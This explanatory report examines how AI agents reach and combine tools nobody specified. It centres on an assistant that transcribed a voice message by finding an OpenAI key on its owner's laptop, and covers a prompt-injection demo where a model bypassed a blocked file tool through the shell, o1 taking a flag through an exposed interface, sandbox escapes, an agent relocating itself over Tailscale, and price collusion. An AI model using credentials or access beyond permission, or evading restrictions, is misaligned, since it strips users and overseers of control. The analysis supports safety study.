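# How AI agents find and combine tools they were not told to use

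## What an agent is given and what it can reach

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with software that lets it act on a computer as well as write text. Builders usually describe an agent by its tools, such as searching the web or editing files and running tests. These descriptions often leave out much of what the agent can do, because the computer it works on also holds programs, files and passwords that aren't listed. For example, one assistant answered a voice message although it had no support for audio.

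### The loop, the harness and the tool call

The word "agent" was vague for a long time. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) recalls gathering 211 definitions on Twitter before he settled on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal determines when the loop should stop.

A language model only produces text, so it relies on another program, called the harness, to act. The harness sends the model a message, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply requests and sends back the result. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract in which the builder states which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model chooses when to call them. The model never receives the code behind an operation, only its name, description, list of parameters and any results it returns.

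In an example from Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a user asks for a list of the Python files in the current folder. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments:

```
{"name": "bash", "input": {"command": "ls *.py"}}
```

The harness runs `ls *.py`, which lists the files whose names end in ".py", and gets two names, `analysis.py` and `process_data.py`. It adds them to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model can now answer the user or request another command, such as one to open one of the two files. If a command calls a program that does not exist, the harness returns the error "command not found" in the same way, and the model can try something else.

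*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before the user's first message reaches the model, the harness adds general instructions, the list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, and the name of the current folder. After every call, it appends the output and queries the model again, until the model replies without calling a tool. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls. Because the model works from this growing log, anything a command prints can influence its next choice, including things the user never mentioned.

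Bolin's sample tool list has four entries, for tools that update a plan, search the web, fetch weather information and run shell commands. The weather tool takes a latitude and a longitude and can do little except report the weather. The shell tool takes a command, and its description reads, in part, "Runs a shell command and returns its output". The two entries look much alike. Anthropic's entry for its shell tool is even shorter, since the builder supplies only a type and a name and the model has learned the rest in training.

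### What a shell opens

A shell is the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs, and it runs inside a terminal window. *What is a shell?*, a page of GNU's manual for the Bash shell, defines it as both a command interpreter and a programming language. It starts whatever program the user names, and it lets the user combine programs, repeat them and save the combination in a file, which then becomes a command with the same status as those that came with the system. An agent with a shell can therefore create new commands for itself.

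This is why a single "run a command" tool lets an agent do so much. With it, the agent can run any installed program its account may run, including programs that search text, convert images, unpack archives and query databases. It can also read any file the account may read, because programs such as `cat` print a file's contents and the harness passes the output to the model. In *How coding agents work*, Willison writes that most coding agents have a dozen or more tools and that the most powerful are those that execute code. For example, a small coding agent that Willison had a model write in 2026, described in *75 posts tagged “llm-tool-use”*, has six tools. Five of them list, read, search, write and edit files, and the sixth runs any shell command, so it can do everything the other five do.

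A shell also exposes environment variables, which are named values (`name=value`) that a program receives when it starts. According to the GNU manual, commands inherit them from the shell that runs them. Many hold ordinary settings, such as the path of the home folder, but developers also use them to store credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give access to an account or service.

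The Codex harness used to pass its own environment to every command, according to OpenAI's *Introduce support for shell_environment_policy*, a note on a change to the Codex code. That environment included `OPENAI_API_KEY`, the key Codex needs to contact OpenAI's models. Nobody had listed the key as a tool, but any command the model proposed could have printed or used it. The change cut the inherited variables to a small core and dropped any whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. OpenAI later made the user's full environment the default again, with the name filter as a separate setting. The filter misses secrets whose names contain none of those words, such as `DB_PASSWORD`, and it doesn't protect files. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists one such file, `auth.json`, which holds the login of Codex users who store their credentials in a file.

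With a network connection, an agent can use its shell to contact any online service that accepts its requests, and with a credential it can use services that require an account. Codex users who let the agent write in their project folder have to opt in before its commands get outbound access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also describes a middle setting that limits traffic according to a policy. Network access also lets an agent add software to the machine. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for a script that fetches a joke from a website. The model installs a library, writes the script, and then runs it. The session keeps its state between commands, so the library is still there when the script runs. An agent may therefore be able to reach more at the end of a task than it could at the start.

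Builders can reduce what an agent can reach, though a list of approved commands is a weak way to do it. Anthropic gives a sample list of nine harmless commands but calls the check "a tripwire for obvious mistakes", because it misses, for instance, two commands joined without a space. Anthropic's main control is to run the whole session inside a container or a virtual machine, where there is less to find. In *Local shell*, OpenAI also tells builders to sandbox execution or set strict lists. Even then, limits can differ between tools. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

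### Four sets of tools

This report distinguishes four sets of tools. The specified tools, S, are the tools and features the builder listed or meant the agent to have. The reachable tools, R, are everything the agent could run or contact from where it operates, listed or not. The used tools, U, are the ones it called on in a given run. The permitted tools, P, are the ones the user or the resource's owner has allowed, or would plainly allow, for the task.

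What an agent uses (U) always lies within what it can reach (R). Most of what its tool list specifies (S) is also reachable, but a listed weather tool becomes unreachable when its server is down. What the agent is permitted to use (P) partly overlaps each of the other sets. The capabilities missing from the tool list are R minus S, which the agent can reach but which were not specified. Overreach is U minus P, what the agent uses without permission.

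Suppose a user asks an agent to count the customers in a file and draft an email telling a colleague the number. The builder gave the agent a shell and a mail tool, expecting it to work with ordinary project files, but the environment also happens to contain a payment key.

| What happens | Specified | Reachable | Used | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent counts the lines with `wc`, a small program nobody mentioned | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
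| The agent sends the email when the user wanted a draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent leaves the payment key alone | No | Yes | No | No |
| The agent uses the payment key to buy a customer database | No | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent that counts lines with `wc` is using a tool that isn't on its list, but it does no harm. Sending the email is overreach, even though the email tool was on the list from the start. An agent can do either without the other, so they need different remedies. Removing the payment key from the environment makes R smaller but does not stop the email. A rule that the agent must ask before sending mail does stop it, but the key remains in the environment.

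Commercial products separate access from permission in their settings. In Codex, an approval policy determines when the agent pauses to ask, and a sandbox mode determines which files and connections it can touch. A user can hand the approvals to an automatic reviewer, but according to OpenAI's documentation, this does not change the sandbox boundary. Anthropic's *Tools reference* for its coding agent Claude Code likewise separates the list of built-in tools from the rules on which of them the agent may use and when it must ask. These settings are only a rough record of permission in the sense used here, because switching off approval prompts to save time does not mean agreeing to let the agent buy a customer database.

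The border of S is less clear than it looks in the table. A builder who lists a shell surely means the agent to use some ordinary commands, arguably including `wc`. People disagree about whether listing a shell specifies everything the agent can reach through it, and how to interpret some of the documented cases depends on the answer.

### The number of possible chains

Much of a shell's power comes from chaining programs, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Unix systems do this with pipelines, which *The Architecture of Open Source Applications* describes as one of the gifts of Unix to computing. *AI agents that use tools* (Varoquaux, 2025) describes the same principle in agents, which gain new capabilities by combining tools and, unlike conventional programs, produce the sequence of steps themselves.

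Take a machine with 50 programs and chains of three different ones. There are 50 choices for the first program, 49 for the second and 48 for the third:

$$50 \times 49 \times 48 = 117{,}600$$

*n* programs allow *n*!/(*n* − *k*)! ordered chains of *k* different programs, so 50 programs allow 117,600 chains of three and 5,527,200 chains of four. The second figure is still far below the number of possible commands, because most programs take options and many machines have hundreds of programs, but it is far above the number of useful ones. For example, the chain `find`, `grep`, `wc` can list all files, keep those with "report" in the name and count them. The reverse order can't do this, because `find` does not read the output of the program before it and just lists every file.

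No builder is going to write down 117,600 chains to mark the few that do something. Trying them all would take an agent almost two weeks at ten seconds each, so it has to search selectively. The loop helps a great deal, because an agent that builds a chain one link at a time, and can tell after each link whether the output is useful, considers at most 50 + 49 + 48 = 147 options. That condition is hard to meet, since an agent can't always tell from an intermediate result whether it will lead to something useful. Varoquaux calls breaking a task into steps a difficult problem, and attributes current models' skill at it to trial-and-error training, which rewards sequences that end in success, and to the language model's knowledge of similar problems.

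### What counts as improvised tool use

In this report, improvised tool use means using a tool that the agent can reach, but that nobody specified or asked for, to complete a task. An agent with a weather tool and a calendar tool isn't improvising when it picks the weather tool to answer a question about rain, because it is only choosing from the list it was given. An agent also isn't improvising if it converts a file with a particular program because the user or an instruction file in the project told it to, even if the job takes a long chain of commands.

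Cases where an agent obeys an attacker do not count either. Willison describes a November 2025 demonstration in which the security firm PromptArmor planted instructions on a web page, and Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page and began collecting the user's credentials. The file tools were blocked from opening the credentials file, and the model then used the command tool, which did not have the same restriction. The attacker supplied the goal, but the model seems to have come up with the workaround itself. The case still does not count because the task came from an attacker, but it is good evidence that blocking one tool from opening a file does not stop the agent from reaching it.

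Improvised tool use can include familiar and harmless actions. A chain of programs may have appeared many times in a model's training data, but its use still counts as improvised if nobody specified the tool or asked for it in the case at hand. Running `wc` to count lines is also improvised if the builder never had that program in mind.

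## An assistant answers a voice message it had no support for

In November 2025, the programmer Peter Steinberger connected WhatsApp to Claude Code so that he could give his computer work from his phone. He tells the story in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*. The first version took him an hour. When a WhatsApp message arrived, a small program called the relay started Claude Code with the message as its prompt, then sent Claude Code's text output back to WhatsApp.

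He spent a few more hours adding support for images, because photographing a poster is often quicker than typing out its text. Soon afterwards he took a birthday trip to Marrakesh. The internet there was unreliable but WhatsApp worked, and he used the relay constantly to translate things and find places. Once, in a hurry, he sent a voice message with a question about a restaurant, although he had built no support for audio. He was puzzled to see a typing indicator appear, and then the assistant answered the question.

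The typing indicator alone meant little because, according to the documentation of warelay, as Steinberger called the relay at the time, the relay shows it while Claude Code runs, whatever Claude Code is doing. The answer was surprising because Claude Code accepted text and images but not sound.

### From an unnamed file to a reply

Steinberger asked the assistant how it had handled the voice message. By his account, it replied that the file had no extension, so it checked the header and found Opus, a common format for compressed audio. It said it converted the file with ffmpeg, a free audio and video program, but couldn't transcribe the result with Whisper, OpenAI's free speech recognition program, because Whisper wasn't installed. It then found an OpenAI key on the machine and sent the file to OpenAI with curl, a program that transfers data over the internet.

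| Step | What the agent had to know | What it had to have access to | Result that led to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the header | A file with no ending still has a format, and its first bytes usually identify it | The saved file and a shell | The file holds Opus audio |
| Convert the file | ffmpeg can turn Opus into WAV, which almost every speech program accepts | ffmpeg | A WAV file, which the model still can't hear |
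| Try Whisper | Whisper turns speech into text | The right to run programs, and perhaps to install them | Whisper is missing |
| Look for a key | OpenAI also offers transcription online, and developers keep keys in environment variables and files | Steinberger's environment or files | An OpenAI key |
| Send the file | The address of the service, the fields it expects and the way curl uploads a file | curl, the key and a network connection | The question as text |
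| Reply | Something about restaurants, or how to look them up | The relay | An answer in WhatsApp |

The setup gave the assistant most of its access. Steinberger had written many command-line programs in the months before, and he says the assistant could use all of them. The sample configuration for warelay also starts Claude Code with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which lets it run commands without asking first. Steinberger doesn't say whether the version he used in Marrakesh had this option. It probably had something like it, because an approval prompt would have appeared on a laptop that nobody was watching.

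The audio probably reached the model through the image support Steinberger had added. A relay that saves an attached photo and gives the model the file's location can do the same with any other attachment.

### How the first bytes identify a file

A file's extension, such as `.ogg` or `.pdf`, is part of its name, so removing it doesn't change the contents. Most formats also have a fixed series of bytes at or near the start. A PDF normally begins with `%PDF`, for example, and a PNG image has the letters PNG in its second, third and fourth bytes.

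WhatsApp voice messages contain Opus sound inside Ogg, a container format that can hold several kinds of audio and video. The standard for this combination is the work of Terriberry, Lee and Giles (2016), in *Ogg Encapsulation for the Opus Audio Codec*. An Ogg file consists of blocks called pages, and every page begins with the letters OggS. In an Ogg Opus file, the first page has a header of 28 bytes, and the letters OpusHead come straight after it. Counting from zero, the telling bytes are these (in hexadecimal, with the letters they stand for):

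```
byte  0:   4F 67 67 53                O g g S
byte 28:   4F 70 75 73 48 65 61 64    O p u s H e a d
```

The first four bytes show only that the file is Ogg, which can hold sound in the older Vorbis format as well as in Opus. The letters at byte 28 show which format it uses. The program `file`, which comes with macOS, compares a file's bytes with a long list of known patterns. For a voice message with no file extension, it prints something like "Ogg data, Opus audio". Steinberger says only that the agent checked the header, so it may have used `file` or printed the opening bytes and recognised the letters itself.

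### From an obstacle to a tool

None of his tellings gives the actual commands. A session that fits the account would look roughly like this, with commands after the dollar signs and results below them:

```
$ file 3f9a
3f9a: Ogg data, Opus audio
$ ffmpeg -i 3f9a voice.wav
$ whisper voice.wav
bash: whisper: command not found
$ printenv | grep OPENAI
OPENAI_API_KEY=...
$ curl ... -F model=whisper-1 -F file=@voice.wav
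{"text": "Hey, what about this restaurant?"}
```

The candidates come from background knowledge. A model whose training data didn't include Whisper would have had no reason to type the name, and it couldn't have found the program by searching the laptop because it wasn't installed. The agent also needed background knowledge to supply the address of OpenAI's transcription service and the fields that a request needs, unless some documentation on the disk listed them. The result of the first command is important because it identifies the unknown file as an Opus recording. The agent then knows that it needs to turn Opus audio into text, a problem programmers have solved in public many times.

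The agent may know that a program exists but not whether it is installed on the laptop, so it has to check. Most checks take about a second and change nothing, so a wrong guess does little harm. Checking can also turn up things that the owner has forgotten. In OpenClaw Tutorials' *OpenClaw Interview*, an unofficial transcript of a video interview, Steinberger describes a friend who asked his assistant to look through his computer and write a narrative of his past year. The assistant found audio files that the friend had recorded every Sunday, more than a year earlier, and no longer remembered.

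Error messages narrow the search further. "Command not found" means the program is missing or isn't where the shell searches, so the agent can install it, look for it elsewhere or try another program. An error about the Python version would need a different fix. With curl, a bad key and a wrong address normally produce different errors, so the agent can usually tell which of the two to change. A failure that produces no message is much harder to recover from. An empty transcript, for instance, could come from a silent recording or a botched conversion.

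Going from a missing program to an OpenAI key may have been a small step, though it looks like the most inventive one. OpenAI released Whisper as a free program and also sells transcription online under the model name `whisper-1`. A model that has learned both facts has a fairly direct reason to look for a way to use the online service when it can't find the program.

### Removing one element at a time

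Without the shell, the agent could not have transcribed the message. Claude Code's file tools can find the recording and its web tools can look up how to transcribe it, but neither can convert or upload a sound file. The agent could still have asked Steinberger to type his question. The builder could also have had the relay transcribe the message before the model saw it. OpenClaw's *Audio / Voice Notes* (2025), a page of the relay's documentation dated November 25, describes an optional setting that does this with any command-line program that prints a transcript.

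Losing ffmpeg would probably have made little difference to the online route. In the sample configuration on that page, the relay sends the voice note to OpenAI without converting it. Steinberger's later instructions for the curl route, published as *openai-whisper-api* under his username, steipete, also include an example that sends an `.ogg` file directly. The agent might have had to add the missing `.ogg` back to the filename, but it may well not have needed to convert the file to WAV. Losing ffmpeg would matter more for a local copy of Whisper, because the standard version uses it to read audio files.

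Without the OpenAI key, the obvious route is to install Whisper or something similar, which can work but can take a while. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the reporter forwarded voice memos to his assistant for transcription, and it downloaded transcription software from GitHub, installed it and saved the transcripts in a document on his desktop. *my own little whisper* (2026) describes setting up a local Whisper on a Mac with Claude's help. The setup took just under 30 minutes and ran into trouble because the Mac defaulted to a version of Python that was too old. Using a key for another transcription service would have been faster, if Steinberger had one on the laptop.

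Without any network, the relay couldn't receive WhatsApp messages and Claude Code couldn't contact the model. If only the agent's own commands were offline, as in some sandboxes, the agent would still have received the voice message but couldn't have used the key or downloaded Whisper. It would have needed a transcriber that was already on the disk, along with its speech model, and by Steinberger's account there wasn't one.

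Write *s* for a shell, *n* for network access from that shell, *w* for a working local Whisper with its model and *f* for ffmpeg. If installations always succeeded, a transcript would be possible exactly when

$$s \land \bigl(n \lor (w \land f)\bigr)$$

The key isn't part of this condition because an agent with a shell and a network connection could install whatever was missing. The key saved time, and it would have been essential if the installation could not have worked, as some accounts suggest.

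### How good the evidence is

Everything known about the chain comes from Steinberger repeating what the agent told him. He has told the story at least five times: in the Fridman and video interviews, on a GitHub livestream (summarised in Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger on Building Clawdbot*, 2026), on the live technology talk show TBPN, and at the TED conference in April 2026 (summarised by machine in Video Highlight's *How I Created OpenClaw, the Breakthrough AI Agent*). His accounts have the same outline but differ on two details.

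| Telling | Time to reply | What happened with Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub livestream, in Stellar Moments | Five seconds | The installation failed |
| TBPN, in Stellar Moments | Ten seconds | An installation error |
| Lex Fridman Podcast | No figure | Not on the machine |
| Video interview, in OpenClaw Tutorials | Ten seconds, then nine | Not on the machine, and the agent "chose not to install" it |
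| TED talk, in Video Highlight | Nine seconds | No mention in the summary |

The times are somewhat doubtful. If the agent ran one command per step, the model had to produce at least six outputs (five commands and a reply). Ten seconds would leave about 1.7 seconds for each, and five seconds would leave less than one. That time also has to cover starting Claude Code, which Steinberger calls slow, and uploading a recording, apparently over a poor connection. The agent may have put several commands into one call, which would save a lot of time, or Steinberger may remember the wait as shorter than it was. Either way, the times are too imprecise to support claims about how efficiently the agent worked.

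The disagreement about Whisper matters more, because Steinberger draws a conclusion from it. He told Fridman that the agent had been clever to avoid the local route, since downloading a speech model "would have been too slow". In the video interview he goes further and says the agent knew this and made a choice. But the explanation he attributes to the agent doesn't mention speed. This is his own inference, and it fits badly with the tellings in which an installation failed, because the agent would then have had to try something else whatever it knew about download times. His inference might still be right if the program was merely missing. A log would show whether the agent tried to install anything, but none of the tellings includes one.

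The agent's explanation may be unreliable, depending on whether the relay continued the same session when Steinberger asked his follow-up question. If it did, the earlier commands were still in the conversation and the model could read them. If each message started a new session, the model had no record of what it had done and would have had to make up a plausible story. Steinberger calls the original setup "one shot", which could mean either. Documentation for a somewhat later version of warelay describes sessions that resume for each sender. That version also logs incoming messages and outgoing replies by default, so its log would help establish the timing but might not show the commands in between.

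Some of the story has outside support. The warelay commit log, where Steinberger (2025) recorded his changes to the code, has an entry for November 28 that reads "sniff mime and keep extensions". Sniffing a file's type means working it out from the contents, as the agent says it did. The entry suggests that the relay had been losing file extensions until then, which fits the story's detail about the unnamed file.

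It is unclear whether Steinberger sent the voice message before or after he wrote the transcription feature. The page on optional transcription is from November 25, and NewReleases' *warelay 1.1.0* lists the same feature in its release notes. A commit log entry for November 30 mentions unwanted messages from a Moroccan number. This suggests a trip around that time but doesn't prove one, since a business can message a visitor weeks later. If he sent the voice message first, the feature may have been his response to it. If he sent it afterwards, the relay already had a place to plug in a transcriber, and "I didn't build that" would need some qualification.

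Steinberger himself observed only a spoken question and an answer to it. That is decent evidence that something turned the speech into text, because Claude Code couldn't take audio and he had set up nothing to transcribe it. The route through ffmpeg and OpenAI is also quite believable, because each step is ordinary for a programmer and the steps fit together. There is almost no evidence for why the agent took that route.

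On the GitHub livestream, Steinberger tells another story from the same trip. He says he joked that someone might steal the laptop, and the agent found Tailscale, a program that links a person's computers into a private network, saw his other machines and moved itself to one in London. If true, this would be a far more striking use of unlisted tools than the transcription. This story also rests on Steinberger's word, and he gives even less detail about the steps.

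### What happened to the feature afterwards

The project soon made the improvised route official. On December 20, 2025, it added OpenClaw's *OpenAI Whisper API (curl)* (2025), a skill, or set of instructions that an agent can load when needed. The skill requires curl and an OpenAI key. It sends a recording to the same kind of service that the agent had used from Marrakesh, so an agent that follows it doesn't have to work out the route itself.

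By January, the software could handle audio without the model. OpenClaw's *Audio / Voice Notes* (2026), dated January 17, describes a feature that is on unless the user turns it off or sets up something else. It looks for three local transcription programs, including Whisper, then for Google's Gemini command-line program, and finally for keys to OpenAI, Groq, Deepgram and Google, in that order. It stops at the first option that works and puts the transcript into the message before the model reads it. This order is close to what the agent reported, with a local program first and a key as the fallback. It is now built into the software, so an OpenClaw assistant that answers a voice message today may only be using a documented feature.

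The feature still works only if the machine has a transcription program or a suitable key for OpenClaw to detect. An assistant running on Steinberger's software on a server was in roughly this position in January 2026. Its users sent voice messages over Telegram, and it could not read them. Its owner suggested uv, a program that installs Python software, told it to use Whisper's smallest model and gave it a password it needed. The assistant then installed uv and Whisper, discovered that it also needed ffmpeg, checked that it had administrator rights, installed ffmpeg and wrote a script to connect them. The job took about 30 minutes, and later messages took three to five seconds each.

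This account is also the assistant's own, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the Marrakesh story, but it shows the owner's help more clearly. The assistant writes that it noticed the gap itself and that the owner contributed only the two suggestions and the password. These made the installation easier where local setups tend to go wrong. The assistant worked out the rest, including the need for ffmpeg and the script. By Steinberger's account, the agent in Marrakesh got no hints, but ffmpeg and a key were already on its machine. Whether it should have used that key is a separate question. The server assistant had to install its tools, but as a result no recording left the server.

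## Four explanations of what these cases show

People disagree about why an agent could answer a voice message its builder had not prepared it for. Some credit general problem-solving skill. Others think the agent repeated steps that are common in its training data, and that the story spread because the attempt happened to work. A more mundane explanation is that the builder had already given the agent everything it needed. Some safety researchers care less about how an agent finds a tool than about whether it should have stopped to ask. These views lead to different predictions and different advice for builders.

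### General skill

Steinberger sees the voice message case as a sign of broad ability. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that getting really good at coding requires being good at "general purpose problem solving", and that this skill carries over to other domains. A programmer who faces an unfamiliar file, whether or not it is a recording, looks for clues, tests a guess and tries something else if it fails.

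In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Andrew Bird extends the argument to computer security. He had asked an agent to book gym classes, and it found flaws in the booking system. He argues that an agent that gets better at understanding large programs, spotting inconsistencies and testing hypotheses also gets better at finding security flaws and chaining them together, because these tasks use the same underlying abilities.

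Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic has released only to selected organisations, offers some support for Bird's argument. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks, and its skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. But programmers spend a lot of time finding and fixing bugs, so training in coding probably includes a fair amount of security work that isn't labelled as such.

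There is also older evidence that coding skill doesn't automatically carry over to tool use. OpenAI's (2024) system card, or safety report, for its o1 models includes tests by METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI. METR found that these models, which reason at length before answering, seemed better than the public models of the time at planning and at writing code in one go, but struggled to use tools and respond to the results in a simple harness. Small changes to the harness improved their performance substantially, so their difficulties were partly due to a poor fit with the harness rather than a lack of skill.

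If general skill is the main cause, agents should improvise more as they get better at coding, even with tools they have never seen. A capable agent that lost one tool would often switch to another. Builders would then have to treat every improvement in coding as a possible improvement in breaking into systems, even if nobody trained for that. Bird would still give agents generous permissions, but he wants people to admit that they are trading safety for usefulness. Steinberger built on the skill as he developed OpenClaw further, making sure the agent had the locations of its source code and documentation, which made it easy for the agent to modify its own software.

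### Familiar routines and untold failures

Steinberger also credits the agent with "so much world knowledge", which fits a less flattering explanation. Each step in Marrakesh was an ordinary programming task, and its result may have been enough to prompt the next one. An agent could complete every step this way even if no single document in its training data contained them all.

*Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) provides the best research basis for this reading. It argues that ordinary tests of tool use mix up discovery with recall, because the tasks come from areas such as code and mathematics that models have seen often in training. In some of the paper's experiments with unfamiliar tools, larger models were less likely than smaller ones to find the useful tool until the researchers told them it existed. The paper doesn't discuss the voice message, so applying its argument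 to that case means extrapolating from simplified tasks to a real laptop.

A person's surprise is weak evidence that an agent has discovered something new. When OpenAI tested o1 on problems from hacking competitions, most of the solutions the models found were shortcuts that the organisers had not foreseen. The organisers meant one problem to require an advanced Python technique, but a simple, ordinary technique solved it. Steinberger may have been surprised for a similar reason, since he was thinking about what he had built for WhatsApp, not what a programmer could do with his laptop.

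Selective reporting could make improvisation look far more reliable than it is. Let *p* be the chance that an improvised attempt succeeds, *a* the chance that someone publishes a success, and *b* the chance that someone publishes a failure. The share of successes among published stories is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Suppose agents make 200,000 attempts and 5% succeed. If users publish one success in 100 and one failure in 10,000, readers see 100 successes and 19 failures. About 84% of the stories describe a success, although 95% of the attempts failed. I made these numbers up, but some bias of this kind seems very likely, because users have little reason to write about an assistant that couldn't read a voice message.

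Researchers also select which cases to report. METR chose the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests for *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, its catalogue of agents acting against their users' intentions. Selection can also hide serious cases, since companies may not notice an incident or may not disclose it. Even with selection, one good log of an agent improvising would show that agents can do this, though not how often they do.

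If agents mostly follow routines, they should do much worse when a task needs unfamiliar programs, and different agents should keep choosing the same popular ones. A builder could then predict many of the routes agents take and either support them, as OpenClaw did when it built transcription into its software, or block them. People who publish impressive cases should also publish how many attempts it took to get them.

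### Access the builder had already given

Steinberger's statement that he had built only image support was true of the relay, but the agent could use everything its shell gave it access to. On this view, the agent already had the capability it used in Marrakesh, and Steinberger had described the agent incorrectly.

*The unauthorized tool call problem* (Czapla, 2026) shows that even an explicit list of tools can be wrong in this way. Czapla saw Claude call a function he had not yet given it, and the call worked because nothing in the software checked it against the list. He wants the companies that sell access to models to check the name of every requested tool against the list and erase any name that isn't on it, so that the call fails. Until they do, he says, developers should add the check to their own code. Jeremy Howard, who designed the software libraries that Czapla uses, calls enforcing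 the list "a clear and simple win" for safety.

Czapla's check would not have changed anything in Marrakesh, because it is for software that does not enforce its tool list. Steinberger's agent ran ffmpeg and curl through its shell, which was on the list. The shell gave the agent access to much more than Steinberger had in mind, and to prevent that he would have had to limit what the shell could reach.

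Several incidents from the summer of 2026 fit this explanation. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Claude models in security tests got into the systems of real organisations after a configuration error connected the tests to the internet. A Meta model got internet access through a similar error and exploited a flaw in an outside service. OpenAI's models, by contrast, escaped a restricted test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the environment's software. That route was technically reachable, but it is a stretch to say that OpenAI had given it to them.

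If the access explanation is right, a full inventory of the machine should include every tool the agent uses, except those it downloads, and removing a tool should end its use, however capable the model is. Both predictions are likely to hold because no agent can use what it can't reach, but for the same reason they explain little. For example, they don't explain why no program had used Steinberger's key to transcribe a voice message earlier, though the key had presumably been on his laptop for some time.

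Models can also behave differently under similar restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) compares a new model for very long tasks with earlier ones. The earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while the new one often kept trying and looked for ways around it. Access makes improvised tool use possible, but this difference must come from something about the models themselves.

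### Conduct

An agent can often see signs that an action is off limits, such as an instruction not to contact an outside service or another person's name on an account. People who focus on conduct think the agent should consider these signs, and ask when it can't tell whether an action is allowed. METR builds this into its measure of overreach, which depends on how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond its intended scope, so an honest mistake about where a task ends would count for little.

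The strongest evidence comes from agents that behave differently despite having similar access. According to The Indian Express, in the tests that Anthropic had accidentally connected to the internet, its latest model stopped attacking once it realised where it was. An older model sometimes continued after seeing evidence that its targets were real. Both models had access to real systems, and a lack of skill doesn't explain why the newer one stopped.

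Poor conduct doesn't require an unlisted tool either. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a simulation in which the model ran a vending machine business and tried to get other players to agree on prices so that they wouldn't undercut one another. It needed only the ability to message them. The prompt had told it to do "what it takes to maximize profits". Anthropic isn't certain how much this wording mattered, but it warns developers to be careful with instructions to maximise one narrow measure. The American Bazaar reports another case from the same model's testing that did involve a tool that wasn't the model's own, an access token for the code-hosting service GitHub.

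OpenAI treats the behavior as something it can change through training. After its long-task model worked around restrictions, OpenAI trained it to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them within their restrictions for longer. METR's word "knowingly" may therefore not fit every case, because an agent that has forgotten an instruction may break it unintentionally. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user.

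If conduct is decisive, changing an agent's instructions or training should change how often it oversteps, even with the same tools and similar skill. Its logs should also sometimes show that it noticed the limit before crossing it. But an agent may stop because it can't find a way to continue, rather than out of restraint. OpenAI says its earlier models were both less persistent and less able to find a way around restrictions. A test of conduct therefore has to use an agent that could have continued.

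### The o1 case

An event from September 2024 can be explained in more than one way. OpenAI was using hacking exercises to test a version of o1-preview that lacked the released model's safety training. In each exercise, the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. In one exercise, a bug in OpenAI's test setup had kept the target system from starting, so the intended solution was impossible.

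The model looked for the cause and came across a management interface that OpenAI had left reachable by mistake. It briefly tried to repair the target, and when that didn't work, it used the interface to get the hidden text directly. OpenAI says its test infrastructure remained secure because it did not rely on the barrier the mistake had opened.

OpenAI called the behaviour "benign" and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from its models. It wrote in the same sentence that the event reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

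Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals give an agent reason to take the same intermediate steps. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any task, so an agent may seek them without valuing them for their own sake. Let *p* be the chance of success without some extra resource and *q* the chance with it. Let *V* be the weight the agent gives to success and *c* the cost of getting the resource, on the same scale. An agent that weighs only these things has reason to get the resource when

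$$(q - p)V > c$$

The same formula applies to finding a hidden text and booking a gym class. An obstacle makes the condition easier to meet because it lowers *p*. For o1, *p* was close to zero because the target system was down, and the open interface made *q* high and *c* low. Training an agent to respect limits in effect raises *c* for resources it has no permission to use.

The two readings fit the facts equally well but lead to different expectations about future agents. If the model was only troubleshooting, similar models will probably take only the access they need for a task. The worry about power seeking is that agents with longer and harder goals will have reason to gather more access, and perhaps to keep it. An agent that collected access it had no use for in its current task would be much stronger evidence of power seeking than o1, which used the interface to finish its assigned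 exercise.

Later evidence has not settled the matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists unauthorised resource acquisition among the behaviours in the summer 2026 incidents. Anthropic says in a risk report on Mythos Preview that it doesn't believe the model has dangerous coherent goals. Both can be right, since an agent can take resources for one task without any plans beyond it.

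The other explanations also fit the o1 case. OpenAI says o1 was better than its older model GPT-4o at breaking down tasks and revising failed plans, which supports the general skill explanation. But much of what o1 did was routine system administration, and OpenAI picked the event as a noteworthy example. It reports results from over 1,200 attempts per model, 12 at each of more than 100 exercises, but doesn't say how many involved similar events. The open interface was a failure of access control. On conduct, the model could have reported that the exercise was broken, but it is rather unclear what is off limits in an exercise about breaking into systems.

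### Where the explanations conflict

Most of these explanations can be true together. For a tool that an agent has no permission to use,

$$P(\text{overreach}) = P(\text{reachable}) \times P(\text{found} \mid \text{reachable}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{found})$$

The builder largely determines whether the tool is reachable. Skill and familiar routines determine whether the agent finds it, and conduct determines whether the agent uses it. If the three chances are 50%, 40% and 10%, the agent oversteps in 2% of tasks, and halving any one of them halves that figure. In practice the chances aren't fully separate, because a skilled agent can make more tools reachable by installing software or finding a security flaw.

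Four questions remain in dispute.

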